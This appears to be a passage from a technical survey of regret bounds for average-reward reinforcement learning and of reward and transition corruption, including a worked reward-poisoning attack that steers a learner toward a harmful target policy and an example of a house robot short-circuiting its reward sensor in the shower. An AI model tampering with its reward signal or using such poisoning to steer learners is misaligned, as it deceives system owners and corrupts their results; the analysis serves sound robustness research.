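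### Why the span replaces the diameter

UCRL2's regret bound depends on the diameter D only because D is an upper bound on the span of the optimistic bias. The span of the true bias can be much smaller. In the hard instance behind the lower bound, the span and the diameter differ only by a constant factor, so a regret bound that uses the span instead of D can also be optimal.

REGAL imposes the limit directly. The user supplies a number H at least as large as the true span, and the learner considers only those MDPs in its confidence set whose span is at most H. The true MDP stays in the set, so the optimistic gain is still at least the true optimal gain, and H replaces D in the regret bound. But nobody has found an efficient way to search the restricted set. Bartlett and Tewari also proposed a variant that doesn't need H, but its bound has an extra factor of √S. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation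 in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* reports a major flaw in that variant's proof, so the variant's guarantee is not safe to rely on.

SCAL replaces the difficult search with span clipping. After each round of value iteration, it lowers any state value that lies more than H above the smallest one:

clipped u(s) = min{ u(s), H + min over s' of u(s') }.

Clipping also deals with the unreachable states that cause problems for UCRL2. Suppose the two-state example lists a third state, z, which the learner can never enter. If UCRL2 can't rule out a 0.001 chance per step of reaching z, it plans as if the wait would average 1,000 steps, each earning 0.9 instead of the maximum reward of 1, so z looks worth about 100 more than the other states. Each additional 0.001 of plausible chance of reaching z then adds 0.1 to an action's value. With clipping at H = 2, the same 0.001 adds at most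 0.002, and z soon stops affecting the learner's choices.

If H is below the true span, clipping removes real value as well as overestimated value, and the guarantee no longer holds. Setting H too high is safer but can increase regret. Shihab and colleagues tested a heuristic clipped learner with increasingly excessive values of H while keeping the environment's transitions fixed. As H increased, the learner's regret rose from 1.8 to 2.6 times its regret with the true span, growing more slowly than H.

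### The price of not knowing the span

A user who doesn't know a safe value for H has to accept a longer burn-in. Zamir and colleagues prove this with two MDPs that differ in a single transition. In both, the agent starts in state 1, where "stay" gives a reward of 1/2, and "leave" gives 0 and reaches state 2 with probability 1/B. In state 2, "stay" gives 1. In the first MDP it keeps the agent in state 2, so the optimal gain is 1 and the span is B. In the second it sends the agent back to state 1, so the best policy never leaves state 1, and the optimal gain and the span are both 1/2.

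To achieve low regret in the first MDP, a learner must find state 2, which takes B uses of "leave" on average. Until it gets there, it can't distinguish the two MDPs, and in the second MDP each use adds 1/2 to its regret. With B = 1,000, the search adds about 500 to the regret in the second MDP and gains nothing. A learner given an upper bound of 1/2 on the span can rule out the first MDP and stay put from the start.

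Suppose someone claims a regret of order √(span·T) + span^α, with α below 2, for a learner that doesn't know the span. Let B be a suitable multiple of √T. In the first MDP, the claimed regret is of order T^(3/4) + T^(α/2), which is less than linear, so the learner must search for state 2. In the second MDP, searching adds more regret than the claimed bound of roughly √(T/2), so the claim is false. At α = 2 this argument fails, because the claimed regret in the first MDP is of order T and the learner no longer has to search. A learner that doesn't know the span therefore can't avoid the span² in the last row of the table, while one that knows the span needs only the first power.

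Part of the burn-in is unavoidable even if the learner knows the span. Zamir and colleagues show that, for D above a modest minimum, there is some MDP on which any learner has expected regret of at least T/4 for every T up to DSA/32. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 100, the learner on such an MDP loses an average of at least a quarter of a unit of reward per step, in expectation, over the first 31,250 steps.

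When the diameter is infinite because a better state is unreachable, no efficient learner can keep its regret logarithmic, as the last section mentioned. Suppose each attempt to reach that state loses 1/2 unit of reward and succeeds with probability p. A learner whose regret at p = 0 is at most C·log T can make only about 2C·log T attempts. If p is actually 1/(2C·log T), there is about a 37% chance that all of them fail, and the learner then keeps losing 1/2 per step. That environment has diameter D = 1/p = 2C·log T, so regret can grow linearly for a number of steps exponential in D.

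TUCRL, proposed in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, has regret of order √T but needs no prior knowledge of the span. It ignores transitions to unseen states from any state-action pair with more than about √(t/SA) visits, and reconsiders them as t grows. On a simulated taxi task with 500 listed states, 100 of them unreachable, UCRL's regret grew linearly while TUCRL learned normally. With the unreachable states removed, UCRL and TUCRL performed similarly, and SCAL, which had a bound on the span, did better than TUCRL. TUCRL is therefore mainly useful to someone who can neither remove the unreachable states nor bound the span.

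### Variance, and environments with little randomness

An MDP with a large span can still be easy if actions have predictable results. Variance-dependent bounds account for this by using the variance of the next state's bias. In the two-state example, every action in either state leads to one state with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The two biases differ by 1, so the variance is always 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

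FOCUS's bound uses Var, the sum of these variances over the steps the learner takes. It replaces the bias with discounted values at γ = 1 − 1/T, which gives the same number here. After a million steps Var is 90,000, so √(Var·SA) is 600, compared with 2,000 for √(span·SAT). KL-UCRL's bound instead sums the variance V over state-action pairs. Its first term is about 850, but the D·√T term adds another 1,100.

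The variance also explains why the optimal rate contains √span and not the span itself. In the hard instance, the bias of the good state is about D/4 above that of the bad one, which squares to D²/16. But the agent moves between them with probability only about 2/D per step, so the variance is about D/8. Zamir and colleagues prove that Var never much exceeds span·T, apart from a term that hardly grows with T, and the optimal worst-case rate follows.

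If every action has a deterministic outcome, Var is zero, so FOCUS's regret bound depends on T only through logarithms, and the remaining term is span·SA. In a deterministic version of the two-state example, that term is 4, ignoring constants and logarithms, while KL-UCRL's bound still contains D·√T, which is 1,000 after a million steps.

This near-constant regret requires two conditions. First, the user must supply the span, because the prior-free setting of FOCUS leaves a term of order √(SAT). Zamir and colleagues sketch a fix that estimates the diameter first. Second, FOCUS assumes the reward function is known. Shihab and colleagues note that if the learner has to estimate noisy rewards, regret of order √(SAT) can remain even when the span is zero, because the learner must still compare noisy actions within each state.

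### The numbers for the two-state example

The first row below gives UCRL2's bound for D ≈ 1.11, S = A = 2 and δ = 0.05. The second row gives another bound by Jaksch and colleagues, on expected regret, which grows only with log T but also depends on the gap between the best and second-best gains, 0.4 here.

| | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2, √T bound | 438,000 (44% of T) | 4.9 million (4.9%) |
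| UCRL2, logarithmic bound | 394,000 (39%) | 526,000 (0.5%) |
| Choosing actions by coin toss | 400,000 (40%) | 40 million (40%) |
| Always toward y | 800,000 (80%) | 80 million (80%) |

After a million steps, the √T bound is still higher than the regret from choosing actions by coin toss. UCRL2's actual regret would be on the order of 1,000, hundreds of times smaller than the bound. In the run described in the last section, it had chosen "toward y" 800 times after about 100,000 steps, which added about 640 to its regret, and its confidence widths would allow few further tries before step 1,000,000.

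The burn-in figures need similar caution, because an algorithm with a very long burn-in can still be usable before it ends. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the burn-in is 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) steps for PMEVI-DT, about 33,000 for EBF, and 16 for FOCUS, whether or not FOCUS is given the span. PMEVI-DT's is so long because its second regret term grows as T^0.45, only slightly more slowly than √T. After a million steps, that term is about 8,000 and the leading term 2,000, so the total is about five times the optimal order.

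The figure of 16 is equally misleading in the other direction. FOCUS adds a bonus of at least 32·H·U/N to the value of an action with N visits, where U is a logarithm that comes to about 21 in a run of a million steps. A wrong action in the example is worth 0.8 less than the right one, so the learner can't reliably dismiss it until its bonus falls to about 0.8. This takes about 1,700 visits if the span is known and H = 2. If the span is unknown, the recommended setting is H = √(T/(S³A)) = 250, and the learner needs about 211,000 visits. A prior-free FOCUS with these constants would still be trying wrong actions at the end of the million steps, long after UCRL2 had mostly stopped.

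Published rates are a poor guide for small problems, where simulating the candidates with their actual constants is more informative. The rates matter more as problems grow, but the burn-in can be very long. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a span of 100, FOCUS has a burn-in of 10¹² steps if the span is known, which is about 32,000 years at one decision per second, and 10¹⁴ steps if it is unknown.

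Regret in real environments can also be much lower than the worst-case bounds suggest. Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process*, study a processor that chooses its speed while jobs with deadlines wait in a queue. The diameter D grows at least as fast as S^(S−2), because a nearly full queue is extremely rare, so the general bounds are too large to be useful even for a short queue. But they prove that for long runs, the regret of a slightly modified UCRL2, which knows which transitions are possible, doesn't depend on S or D. Rare states contribute so little to the average reward that the learner doesn't need to know them well. For a structured problem, it's worth looking for a bound that uses the structure before ruling out an algorithm because of its general bound.

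### What a regret bound leaves open

A regret bound limits only the total reward lost, so it doesn't guarantee that the learner settles on one policy. TUCRL, for example, keeps returning to exploratory episodes at growing intervals. This matters to anyone who wants to stop learning and deploy the current policy. A user who froze UCRL2 during the detour in the last section would be left with a policy whose gain is 0.5, after 100,000 mostly successful steps.

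Guarantees for a final policy are a separate kind of result, and the strongest ones assume a simulator that can produce a transition from any state and action on request. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) shows that on the order of S·A·(span + 1)·log(SA/δ)/τ² samples are enough to find a policy whose gain is within τ of the optimum. The method draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, then solves the estimated MDP with a suitable discount factor. If an accurate simulator exists, learning in it first avoids the losses from exploring in the real system.

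Some guarantees also require the run length T to be known in advance. FOCUS needs T as an input, so its guarantee ends at step T. The older UCRL2 has a guarantee that holds for any T without resets, which is a practical advantage for an agent meant to run indefinitely.

The guarantee also doesn't cover safety during exploration. At a hundred million steps, UCRL2's √T bound allows about six million uses of "toward y", at any time and in any order. If one of them causes an accident, it counts toward regret only through the recorded reward, which can't fall below 0. An optimistic learner is especially at risk of such accidents because it seeks out the actions it knows least about.

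A regret bound holds only for the environment that the feedback describes. With the reversed reward signal from the first section, UCRL2's observed regret after a hundred million steps is still at most 4.9 million, with the same 95% probability. When this bound holds, the true regret is at least about 75 million out of a possible 80 million, because every step that adds nothing to the observed regret adds 0.8 to the true regret. A tighter bound on the observed regret would make the minimum true regret even higher.

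## Stating what may be corrupted and how it is counted

No learner can guarantee low true regret if every kind of corruption is possible. In the two-state example, an agent that observes a reward of 0 in x and 1 in y can't tell whether y is the better state or the signal is reversed. If it spends a share f of its time in x, it loses f − 0.1 per step if the signal is genuine and 0.9 − f if the signal is reversed. The two losses add up to 0.8, so at least one is 0.4 or more, which is what an agent loses by tossing a coin. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves more generally that if every reward function and every corruption of it is possible, no agent's worst-case regret is less than half that of the worst possible agent.

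Every guarantee on true regret therefore assumes some limit on the corruption, and researchers set this limit in different ways. The term C in two bounds can stand for quantities that differ by a factor of a thousand. To compare the bounds, a reader needs to know what the corrupter can change, what it knows, when it acts, what its goal is, and which measures of corruption and regret each bound uses.

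### False records and real changes

Corruption can alter the reward or the next state, either in the learner's record or in the environment itself. If a sensor misreports a reward, the environment is unaffected, and the learner loses reward only if the false report changes its later actions. If the agent is actually moved to another state, it loses reward however well it plays. In the two-state example, the bias of x is 1 higher than that of y, so an agent that always plays "toward x" loses about 100 units of reward if it is forced from x to y 100 times, but loses nothing from 100 misreported rewards. In an MDP with a span of 100, an agent can lose 100 units from a single forced move.

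If a sensor misreports the state, the agent's true state doesn't change, but the agent chooses an action for the state it believes it is in. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares this attack with others in a grid where an agent walks towards a goal and should avoid lava. The attacker can interfere only in certain unmonitored regions. The agent's total reward was −100 when the attacker misreported its position, 0 when the attacker actually moved it, and −160 when the attacker replaced its actions. Moving the agent did the least damage because the agent left the lava immediately, even though this seems the most powerful of these attacks.

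Rakhsha and colleagues study an attacker who corrupts transitions by altering the probabilities from which the environment draws the next state, so the agent actually moves to the state drawn. They consider this more natural than false rewards in inventory management, where supply and demand determine the next stock level.

### What the corrupter knows and wants

The attacker in Rakhsha and colleagues' model knows the true rewards and transition probabilities but not the learner's algorithm. It wants the learner to follow a target policy π†. For an agent that plans from a given model, they express this aim through the margin ε: in the corrupted environment, the gain of π† must exceed that of every other policy by at least ε. A learner may never settle on one policy, so for learners they measure the share of steps on which the action differs from the target:

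AvgMiss(T) = (1/T) · (number of steps up to T with a_t ≠ π†(s_t)).

The attack succeeds if this share shrinks to zero as T grows.

Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, assume a corrupter that knows the learner's algorithm and whole history. The corrupter tries to maximise the learner's regret, whichever wrong actions that involves.

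The attacker's aim matters because a bound on true regret limits steering towards a target policy only if that policy loses reward. If the target policy loses 0.01 per step, a true regret bound of 1,000 still allows up to 100,000 steps on it. Suppose a supplier wants a purchasing agent to favour its goods over equally profitable ones. A regret bound would not prevent this, so the purchaser would need a bound on the number of steps that match the supplier's target policy.

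### Five kinds of limit

**A total budget** caps the sum of the changes. If c_t measures the change at step t, the condition is

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≤ C.

For rewards, c_t can be the difference between the observed and the genuine reward. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measure changes to rewards and transitions with a single number. They work with episodes of H steps and scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1/H. Their c_t for episode t is

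c_t = H · max over s, a and V of | r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s') − r_t(s,a) − Σ P_t(s'|s,a)V(s') |,

where r_t and P_t are the altered rewards and transition probabilities, and V gives each state any value from 0 to 1. The formula measures how far the corruption could shift the right side of a Bellman equation.

They also use another total, √(T·Σc_t²), which is larger when the changes are concentrated in a few steps. If a corrupter changes 100 of 10,000 rewards by 1 each, the plain sum is 100 and the other total is 1,000. If it spreads the same amount of change evenly over all the steps, both are 100.

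*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) defines C as the number of corrupted episodes. An episode with one slightly wrong reward therefore counts as much as one that was completely rewritten. An agent that never restarts has no episodes, so the paper's guarantee doesn't apply to it directly.

**A fixed share of altered steps** suits a sensor that fails at a steady rate, since the number of failures then grows with T. This is called Huber contamination. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, apply it to the rewards in discounted tasks:

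observed reward ~ (1 − λ) · R(s,a) + λ · Q, with λ < 1/2.

The learner observes a draw from the true reward distribution R(s,a) with probability 1 − λ and a draw from Q with probability λ. The corrupter can choose any Q, including one that depends on the history or produces very large values, but it cannot choose which steps to alter.

This restriction protects rarely played actions. With λ = 0.01, the corrupter alters about 10,000 rewards in a million steps. If the learner plays "toward y" 1,000 times, about 10 of those rewards are false. A corrupter with a total budget of 10,000 that can choose which steps to corrupt could falsify all 1,000.

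A reward channel that is always wrong in some states returns f_s(r(s)) instead of the true reward r(s), where f_s is a fixed function for each state. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives the example of a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. The paper limits the corruption by assuming that some states are known to be safe and that at most a given number of the others are corrupt. It rejects the assumption that the error is small everywhere, because in its examples the observed reward is high where the true reward is close to zero.

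In this model, the agent's behaviour determines how often it receives false rewards. Suppose that in the two-state example the channel reports the true reward in x but reports 1 in y, where the true reward is 0. Every policy then has an observed gain of 1, so observed regret is zero whatever the agent does. The policy "always toward x" receives a false reward on 10% of steps, and "always toward y" receives one on 90%.

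*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) studies a similar model for transitions, in which an adversary chooses the transitions freely at a few fixed steps of every episode while the others stay the same. The model is meant for cases such as a network with one vulnerable router. A total corruption budget fits such cases badly because the vulnerable step can use up some of it in every episode.

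**A variation budget** limits how much the environment changes from one step to the next. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, use one budget for rewards and one for transitions:

B_r = Σ max over s, a of | r_{t+1}(s,a) − r_t(s,a) |

B_p = Σ max over s, a of ‖ P_{t+1}(·|s,a) − P_t(·|s,a) ‖₁.

The variation-budget model describes real drift, such as changing demand. A lasting change adds to a variation budget once, but adds to a total budget at every step after it occurs. If the reward shifts permanently by 1 halfway through 10,000 steps, B_r is 1, while the total deviation from the original rewards is 5,000. For 100 isolated rewards that are wrong by 1, C is 100 but B_r is about 200, because each change counts again when the reward returns to normal.

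**A set of possible environments** describes a fixed environment that the designer knows only roughly. If U is the set, a policy's worst-case gain is

min over M in U of ρ(π, M),

and robust planning looks for the policy with the highest worst-case gain. If "toward x" could lead to x with any probability from 0.7 to 0.9 in the two-state example, the worst-case gain of always playing it is 0.7. One can also take the largest regret over the set.

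All the feedback in this model is uncorrupted, and UCRL2's bound holds in every communicating MDP. The set therefore matters mainly when an agent learns in one environment, such as a simulator, and then acts in another without learning further.

### Two ways of counting the same corruption

An adversary can do more damage if it sees the learner's action before choosing its corruption. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* calls an adversary strong if it sees both the action and the genuine reward first, and weak if it must fix its change to every action's reward in advance. A strong adversary can save its budget for rarely played actions. Adding 1 to each of ten rewards shifts the average of 100 observations by 0.1, but the average of 10,000 observations by only 0.001. Some randomised learners are especially exposed because they estimate rewards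 by dividing each observed reward by the probability of the action they played. If that probability is 0.01, an error of 1 in the observed reward shifts the estimate by 100.

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that this difference in timing is equivalent to a difference in counting. In both counts, the corrupter plans a change c_t(a) for every action before the learner acts:

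applied count = Σ |c_t(a_t)|

prepared count = Σ max over a of |c_t(a)|.

The applied count includes only the change to the action a_t that the learner plays. It corresponds to a strong adversary, which reacts to the learner's action, because reacting to the action is equivalent to planning a reaction to each possible action in advance. The prepared count includes the largest change planned for any action and corresponds to a weak adversary.

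Suppose a corrupter is prepared to lower the observed reward of action b by 1 in each of T rounds, but the learner plays b only n times. The applied count is n and the prepared count is T. If b is the best action, n may be small because the corruption has led the learner to avoid b.

If the corrupter in the two-state example reports 0 instead of 1 whenever the learner plays "toward x" in x, the "switch" policy has the highest observed gain, 0.5. A learner that plays the corrupted action in x 1,000 times in a million steps, and otherwise follows "switch", has a true regret of about 400,000. The applied count is 1,000, while the prepared count is a million if it covers all state-action pairs. Ignoring constants, a bound of √T + C on true regret would fail here if C were the applied count, because it would be only 2,000. If C were the prepared count, the bound would be about a million, which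 is above the true regret.

The applied count is never larger than the prepared count, so a bound in the applied count is stronger than an otherwise identical one in the prepared count. But the two kinds of bound often differ in other factors too. For linear bandits, in which the reward is a linear function of d features, the best bounds multiply the applied count by d and the prepared count by √d.

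The two counts can be equal when the learner is deterministic, as UCRL2 is. A corrupter that can predict the next action needs to prepare a change only when the learner is about to play the targeted action, so both counts in the example are then 1,000. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that no deterministic learner can achieve the smaller multiplier √d for linear bandits.

Liu, Wang and Fang count changes to an action's mean reward instead of changes to individual rewards. If a fair coin decides whether the reward is 0 or 1, swapping every 0 and 1 changes each reward by 1 but leaves the mean unchanged. Rakhsha and colleagues measure an attack on a planning agent by the change to its table of rewards, and an attack on a learner by the changes over time. Reversing the signal in the two-state example changes the table's four entries by 4 in total, while the applied count is T.

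### Which benchmark

Some authors measure regret on the altered rewards even when only the record is false and the owner bears the true regret, which can make their bounds look better. Liu, Wang and Fang convert such bounds for bandits into bounds on true regret by adding C. Lykouris and colleagues compare the learner with the best policy in each episode's altered environment, and show that this regret is at most the regret in the uncorrupted environment plus C·H. According to Schlisselberg and colleagues, the best known bounds for episodic tasks include separate budgets for rewards and transitions when the benchmark is the uncorrupted environment, but only the transition budget when it is the corrupted one.

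When the environment really changes, the benchmark can be the best single policy for the whole run or the best policy for each step. Cheung and colleagues use the latter in their dynamic regret,

Σ (ρ*_t − E[r_t]),

where ρ*_t is the optimal gain of the environment as it stands at step t. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) also uses dynamic regret and describes it as harder to analyse but more useful.

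The choice of benchmark makes a large difference when the reward moves from x to y halfway through 10,000 steps. Each of the four fixed policies earns about 5,000, and so does an agent that picks actions by coin toss. This agent has almost no regret compared with the best fixed policy, but its dynamic regret is about 4,000 because the optimal gain is 0.9 throughout.

### Describing a system

The table lists the choices that a guarantee has to match. The third column describes the reversed reward signal in the two-state example, assuming a wiring fault causes it.

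| Question | Possible answers | Reversed signal | Your system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the corruption change? | Reward, state or action | Reward | |
| Does the environment change, or only the record? | Environment, record or both | Record | |
| What does the corrupter know? | Environment, algorithm, past record | Nothing | |
| When does it act? | Before or after seeing the action | Before: the fault is permanent | |
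| What does it want? | A target policy, high regret or nothing | Nothing | |
| What limits the corruption? | Total budget, share of steps, set of states, variation budget or set of environments | Set of states: here, both | |
| How does the guarantee count it? | Applied or prepared; by size, steps or episodes | Applied, by size | |
| How large is it over the planned run? | A number to compare with T | T | |
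| Which reward matters to the owner? | Genuine or altered | Genuine | |
| What is the benchmark? | Best policy without corruption, best fixed policy with it, or best policy at each step | Best policy without corruption, with a gain of 0.9 | |

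## Corrupted rewards: can the learner be steered, and at what cost?

In an ergodic MDP, a corrupter who can report rewards of any size can steer a no-regret learner to any policy, and the total change it has to make grows more slowly than time. Rakhsha and colleagues prove this by constructing the false rewards explicitly. The owner of a system can use the same construction as an exposure test: pick a policy that would do harm, then calculate how much false reward would make a learner adopt it. The answer can change completely if the learner accepts only rewards within a fixed range.

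### The smallest change that makes a target policy best

Checking the margin ε directly would mean comparing the target policy π† with every other policy, and with 20 states and 4 actions there are about a trillion of them. Rakhsha and colleagues show that it's enough to compare π† with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. There are S(A − 1) of them, or 60 here.

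The proof uses the fact that a policy is optimal if no change of action in a single state improves it, so a target that beats all its neighbours is the best policy overall. If a policy differs from the target in several states, there is at least one of them where switching to the target's action doesn't lower the gain, because the target is better. The resulting policy differs from the target in one state fewer. Repeating this step eventually produces a neighbour, whose gain is at least ε below the target's. The gain never fell along the way, so the original policy's gain is also at least ε below the target's.

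The size of the necessary change follows from comparing the target with each neighbour in the uncorrupted environment:

χ(s,a) = max{ 0, [ ρ(neighbour) − ρ(π†) + ε ] / μ(s) }.

The neighbour plays action a in state s and otherwise follows the target, and μ(s) is the share of its time that it spends in s. The numerator is the amount by which the neighbour's gain has to fall. Lowering r(s,a) by 1 lowers that gain by μ(s), so dividing the numerator by μ(s) gives the required reduction in the reward. The target never plays a in s, so its gain doesn't change. Subtracting χ(s,a) from each reward r(s,a) is the smallest corruption that leaves the target's own rewards untouched.

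Suppose the target in the two-state example is "always toward y", the worst of the four policies, and the margin is 0.1. Its neighbour in x is "stay put", and its neighbour in y is "switch". Both have a gain of 0.5 and spend half their time in the state where they differ from the target, so both values of χ are

(0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1) / 0.5 = 1.0.

The corrupter therefore lowers both rewards for "toward x" by 1 and leaves the rewards for "toward y" alone.

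| Action | Genuine reward in x | Reported reward in x | Genuine reward in y | Reported reward in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward x | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toward y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With these reports, "always toward y" keeps its gain of 0.1, while the gain of both neighbours falls to 0. The gain of "always toward x", the policy that is actually best, falls to −0.1.

A corrupter who may also change the target's own rewards can sometimes manage with smaller changes. Finding them is an optimisation problem:

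minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ₚ subject to ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(neighbour) + ε for every neighbour,

where R and R̂ are the genuine and the false reward tables and a hat on ρ marks a gain calculated with the false rewards. The choice of p determines how to measure the change: p = 1 adds up the changes to all entries, and p = ∞ takes the largest one. The transitions stay fixed, so each gain is a weighted sum of rewards and the constraints are linear. This makes the problem convex, and standard software can solve it.

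In their Theorem 1, Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the problem always has a solution and bound its cost:

(α/2) · max χ ≤ ‖R̂ − R‖ₚ ≤ ‖χ‖ₚ.

The coefficient α is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs, where overlap is the sum of the smaller probability for each next state. In the example, "toward x" and "toward y" overlap by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound of 0.1 and an upper bound of 1.0 on the largest single change the corrupter needs. The actual minimum is 0.5, which the corrupter achieves by raising both rewards for "toward y" and lowering both for "toward x" by 0.5 each.

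This smaller change is better for the corrupter if the victim is a planner that receives a finished model of the environment, but it requires far more total corruption against a learner. Once the learner has adopted "always toward y", the corrupter has to add 0.5 to the reward at every step, which adds up to about 500,000 over a million steps. If the corrupter leaves the target's rewards untouched, it only has to change rewards when the learner deviates from the target.

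### Why low regret helps the corrupter

The corrupter's total cost now depends on how often the learner deviates. Lemma 2 of Rakhsha and colleagues bounds this number using the learner's own regret guarantee. The proof takes three steps, all within the corrupted environment:

1. A neighbour's gain is at least ε below the target's, and the neighbour deviates on a share μ(s) of its steps. Each deviation therefore loses at least ε/μ(s). If μ_max is the largest of these shares over all neighbours, every deviation loses at least ε/μ_max.
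2. The expected reward at each step equals the target's gain, minus the loss from any deviation, plus the bias of the current state minus the expected bias of the next one. Over the whole run the bias terms cancel, apart from the first and last. They contribute at most 2·max|h|, where h is the bias under the target policy, with its long-run average set to zero.
3. The losses from all deviations therefore add up to no more than the observed regret plus 2·max|h|.

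Dividing by the minimum loss gives

expected deviations ≤ (μ_max/ε) · (expected observed regret + 2·max|h|).

The right side grows more slowly than T for any no-regret learner, so the share of steps on which the learner deviates from the target tends to zero. Theorem 3 then bounds the total change the corrupter makes to the rewards. Each deviation requires a change of at most max χ and the other steps require none, so the total is at most max χ times the bound on deviations.

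In the example, each deviation loses 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Suppose the learner has an observed regret of 2,000 after a million steps. The largest absolute bias is 0.9, so by the lemma the learner makes at most 5 × (2,000 + 1.8) ≈ 10,000 deviations. The corrupter changes the reward by 1.0 at each deviation, for a total of about 10,000. If the learner makes all 10,000 deviations, it plays "toward y" on the other 990,000 steps and loses 0.8 each time. Its true regret is 792,000, or about 0.8 per step, although 99% of the rewards it received were genuine.

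The total of 10,000 is the applied count, while the prepared count is a million.

The corrupter needs to falsify fewer rewards to steer a better learner. If observed regret grows as √T and reaches 20,000 after a hundred million steps, the lemma allows at most 100,000 deviations. The corrupter then needs to falsify at most one reward in a thousand, while the true regret remains about 0.8 per step. If an agent instead played the apparently worse action on a random tenth of its steps forever, the corrupter would have to falsify 100,000 rewards per million steps. But the extra exploration would give the agent little protection, since it would still lose 0.72 per step. Lemma 2 also limits what any defence can achieve, because a learner with low regret in the corrupted environment can't avoid the target there.

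The choice of margin also affects the price. Each deviation changes the reward by χ and loses ε/μ(s), so the corrupter pays

[ ρ(neighbour) − ρ(π†) + ε ] / ε

per unit of observed regret, with both gains again taken from the uncorrupted environment. This ratio is 5 in the example. Raising the margin to 0.4 would lower it to 2, because the learner would make fewer deviations even though each one would need a larger change. The saving is smaller if the wider range of rewards increases the learner's regret.

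The corrupter's guarantee is only as tight as the regret bound it relies on. UCRL2's √T bound for the example is 4.9 million after a hundred million steps, and it doubles here because the reported rewards span a range of 2 instead of 1. The doubled bound would allow about 49 million deviations, nearly half of all steps. Simulating the learner on the false rewards would give the owner a more realistic estimate.

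*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the same paper, gives a counterpart for learners that maximise discounted reward. Its measure is the number of steps on which the learner takes an action that no near-optimal policy would choose. If the target beats every other policy by the margin, this equals the number of deviations from the target. The result covers common methods such as Q-learning, which learns the discounted value of each state-action pair directly.

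Rakhsha and colleagues also tested the corruption in simulation, on a chain of four states with two actions, "left" and "right". An action moved the agent in the intended direction with probability 0.9, and otherwise the next state was random. The two middle states gave a reward of 0.5, the right end gave −0.5 and the left end gave −2.5. The target was to go right in every state, with a margin of 0.1. The learner was UCRL, the predecessor of UCRL2, but the corrupter did not rely on knowing which algorithm the learner used.

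The published curves average 20 runs. When the corrupter left the target's rewards untouched, the learner came to follow the target and the average cost per step fell towards zero. When the corrupter used the solution to the general optimisation problem, its total cost grew linearly, as the theory predicts. A second environment with nine states showed the same pattern.

These experiments confirm the mechanism but give little evidence of how exposed a realistic system would be. The corrupter knew every reward and transition probability, both environments were tiny, and nothing restricted the false rewards to a plausible range. The experiments also don't show which learning algorithms are most vulnerable, as the paper acknowledges.

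Calculating the learner's exposure to corrupted rewards is fast when the environment fits in a table. Finding false rewards that leave the target policy's rewards unchanged took 0.0003 seconds with four states and 0.6 seconds with 100.

The test requires an ergodic environment. If the target never visits some state, a policy that differs from it only in that state can have the same gain, so no false rewards can create a margin between the two. States that a neighbour rarely visits, where μ(s) is small and χ is large, cause a milder version of this problem.

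### What a fixed reward range prevents

The false rewards in the example include a −1, but UCRL2's guarantee assumes rewards between 0 and 1. A learner that knows this range can reject the −1, for example by recording 0 whenever it receives a negative reward. The recorded reward for "toward x" in y then equals its true value, and the policy with the highest observed gain is "switch", at 0.5. The corruption still does damage, but it no longer steers the learner to the corrupter's target.

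An attacker can steer the learner with little corruption while keeping rewards within a range if and only if, for every action the target doesn't use, χ(s,a) is no larger than the distance from the genuine reward to the bottom of the range. "Toward x" in y fails this test because its genuine reward is already 0. Reducing the margin ε doesn't help, since χ is still 0.8 when ε is 0.

The corrupter then has to change the target's own rewards, and it pays for this at every step. If μ†(s) is the share of time that the target policy spends in s, the cheapest fixed set of false rewards solves

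minimise Σ μ†(s) · | R̂(s,π†(s)) − R(s,π†(s)) |

subject to the same conditions on neighbours as before, with every false reward between 0 and 1. The sum is the long-run cost per step once the learner follows the target.

In the example, let u and v be the false rewards for "toward y" in x and in y. The corrupter sets both rewards for "toward x" to 0, the lowest value available. The target must then satisfy one condition for each neighbour:

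0.1u + 0.9v ≥ 0.5v + 0.1 (against "stay put")

0.1u + 0.9v ≥ 0.5u + 0.1 (against "switch")

The cost per step is 0.1(1 − u) + 0.9v, since the target spends a tenth of its time in x and the rest in y. This is smallest at u = v = 0.2, where both conditions hold with equality, and comes to 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26 per step, or 260,000 over a million steps. The same target cost about 10,000 when rewards could be negative.

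With a smaller margin ε, the minimum cost is 0.1 + 1.6ε per step. A margin of 0.01 would lower it to 0.116, but each deviation would then lose only 0.02, so an observed regret of 2,000 would allow about 100,000 deviations instead of 10,000.

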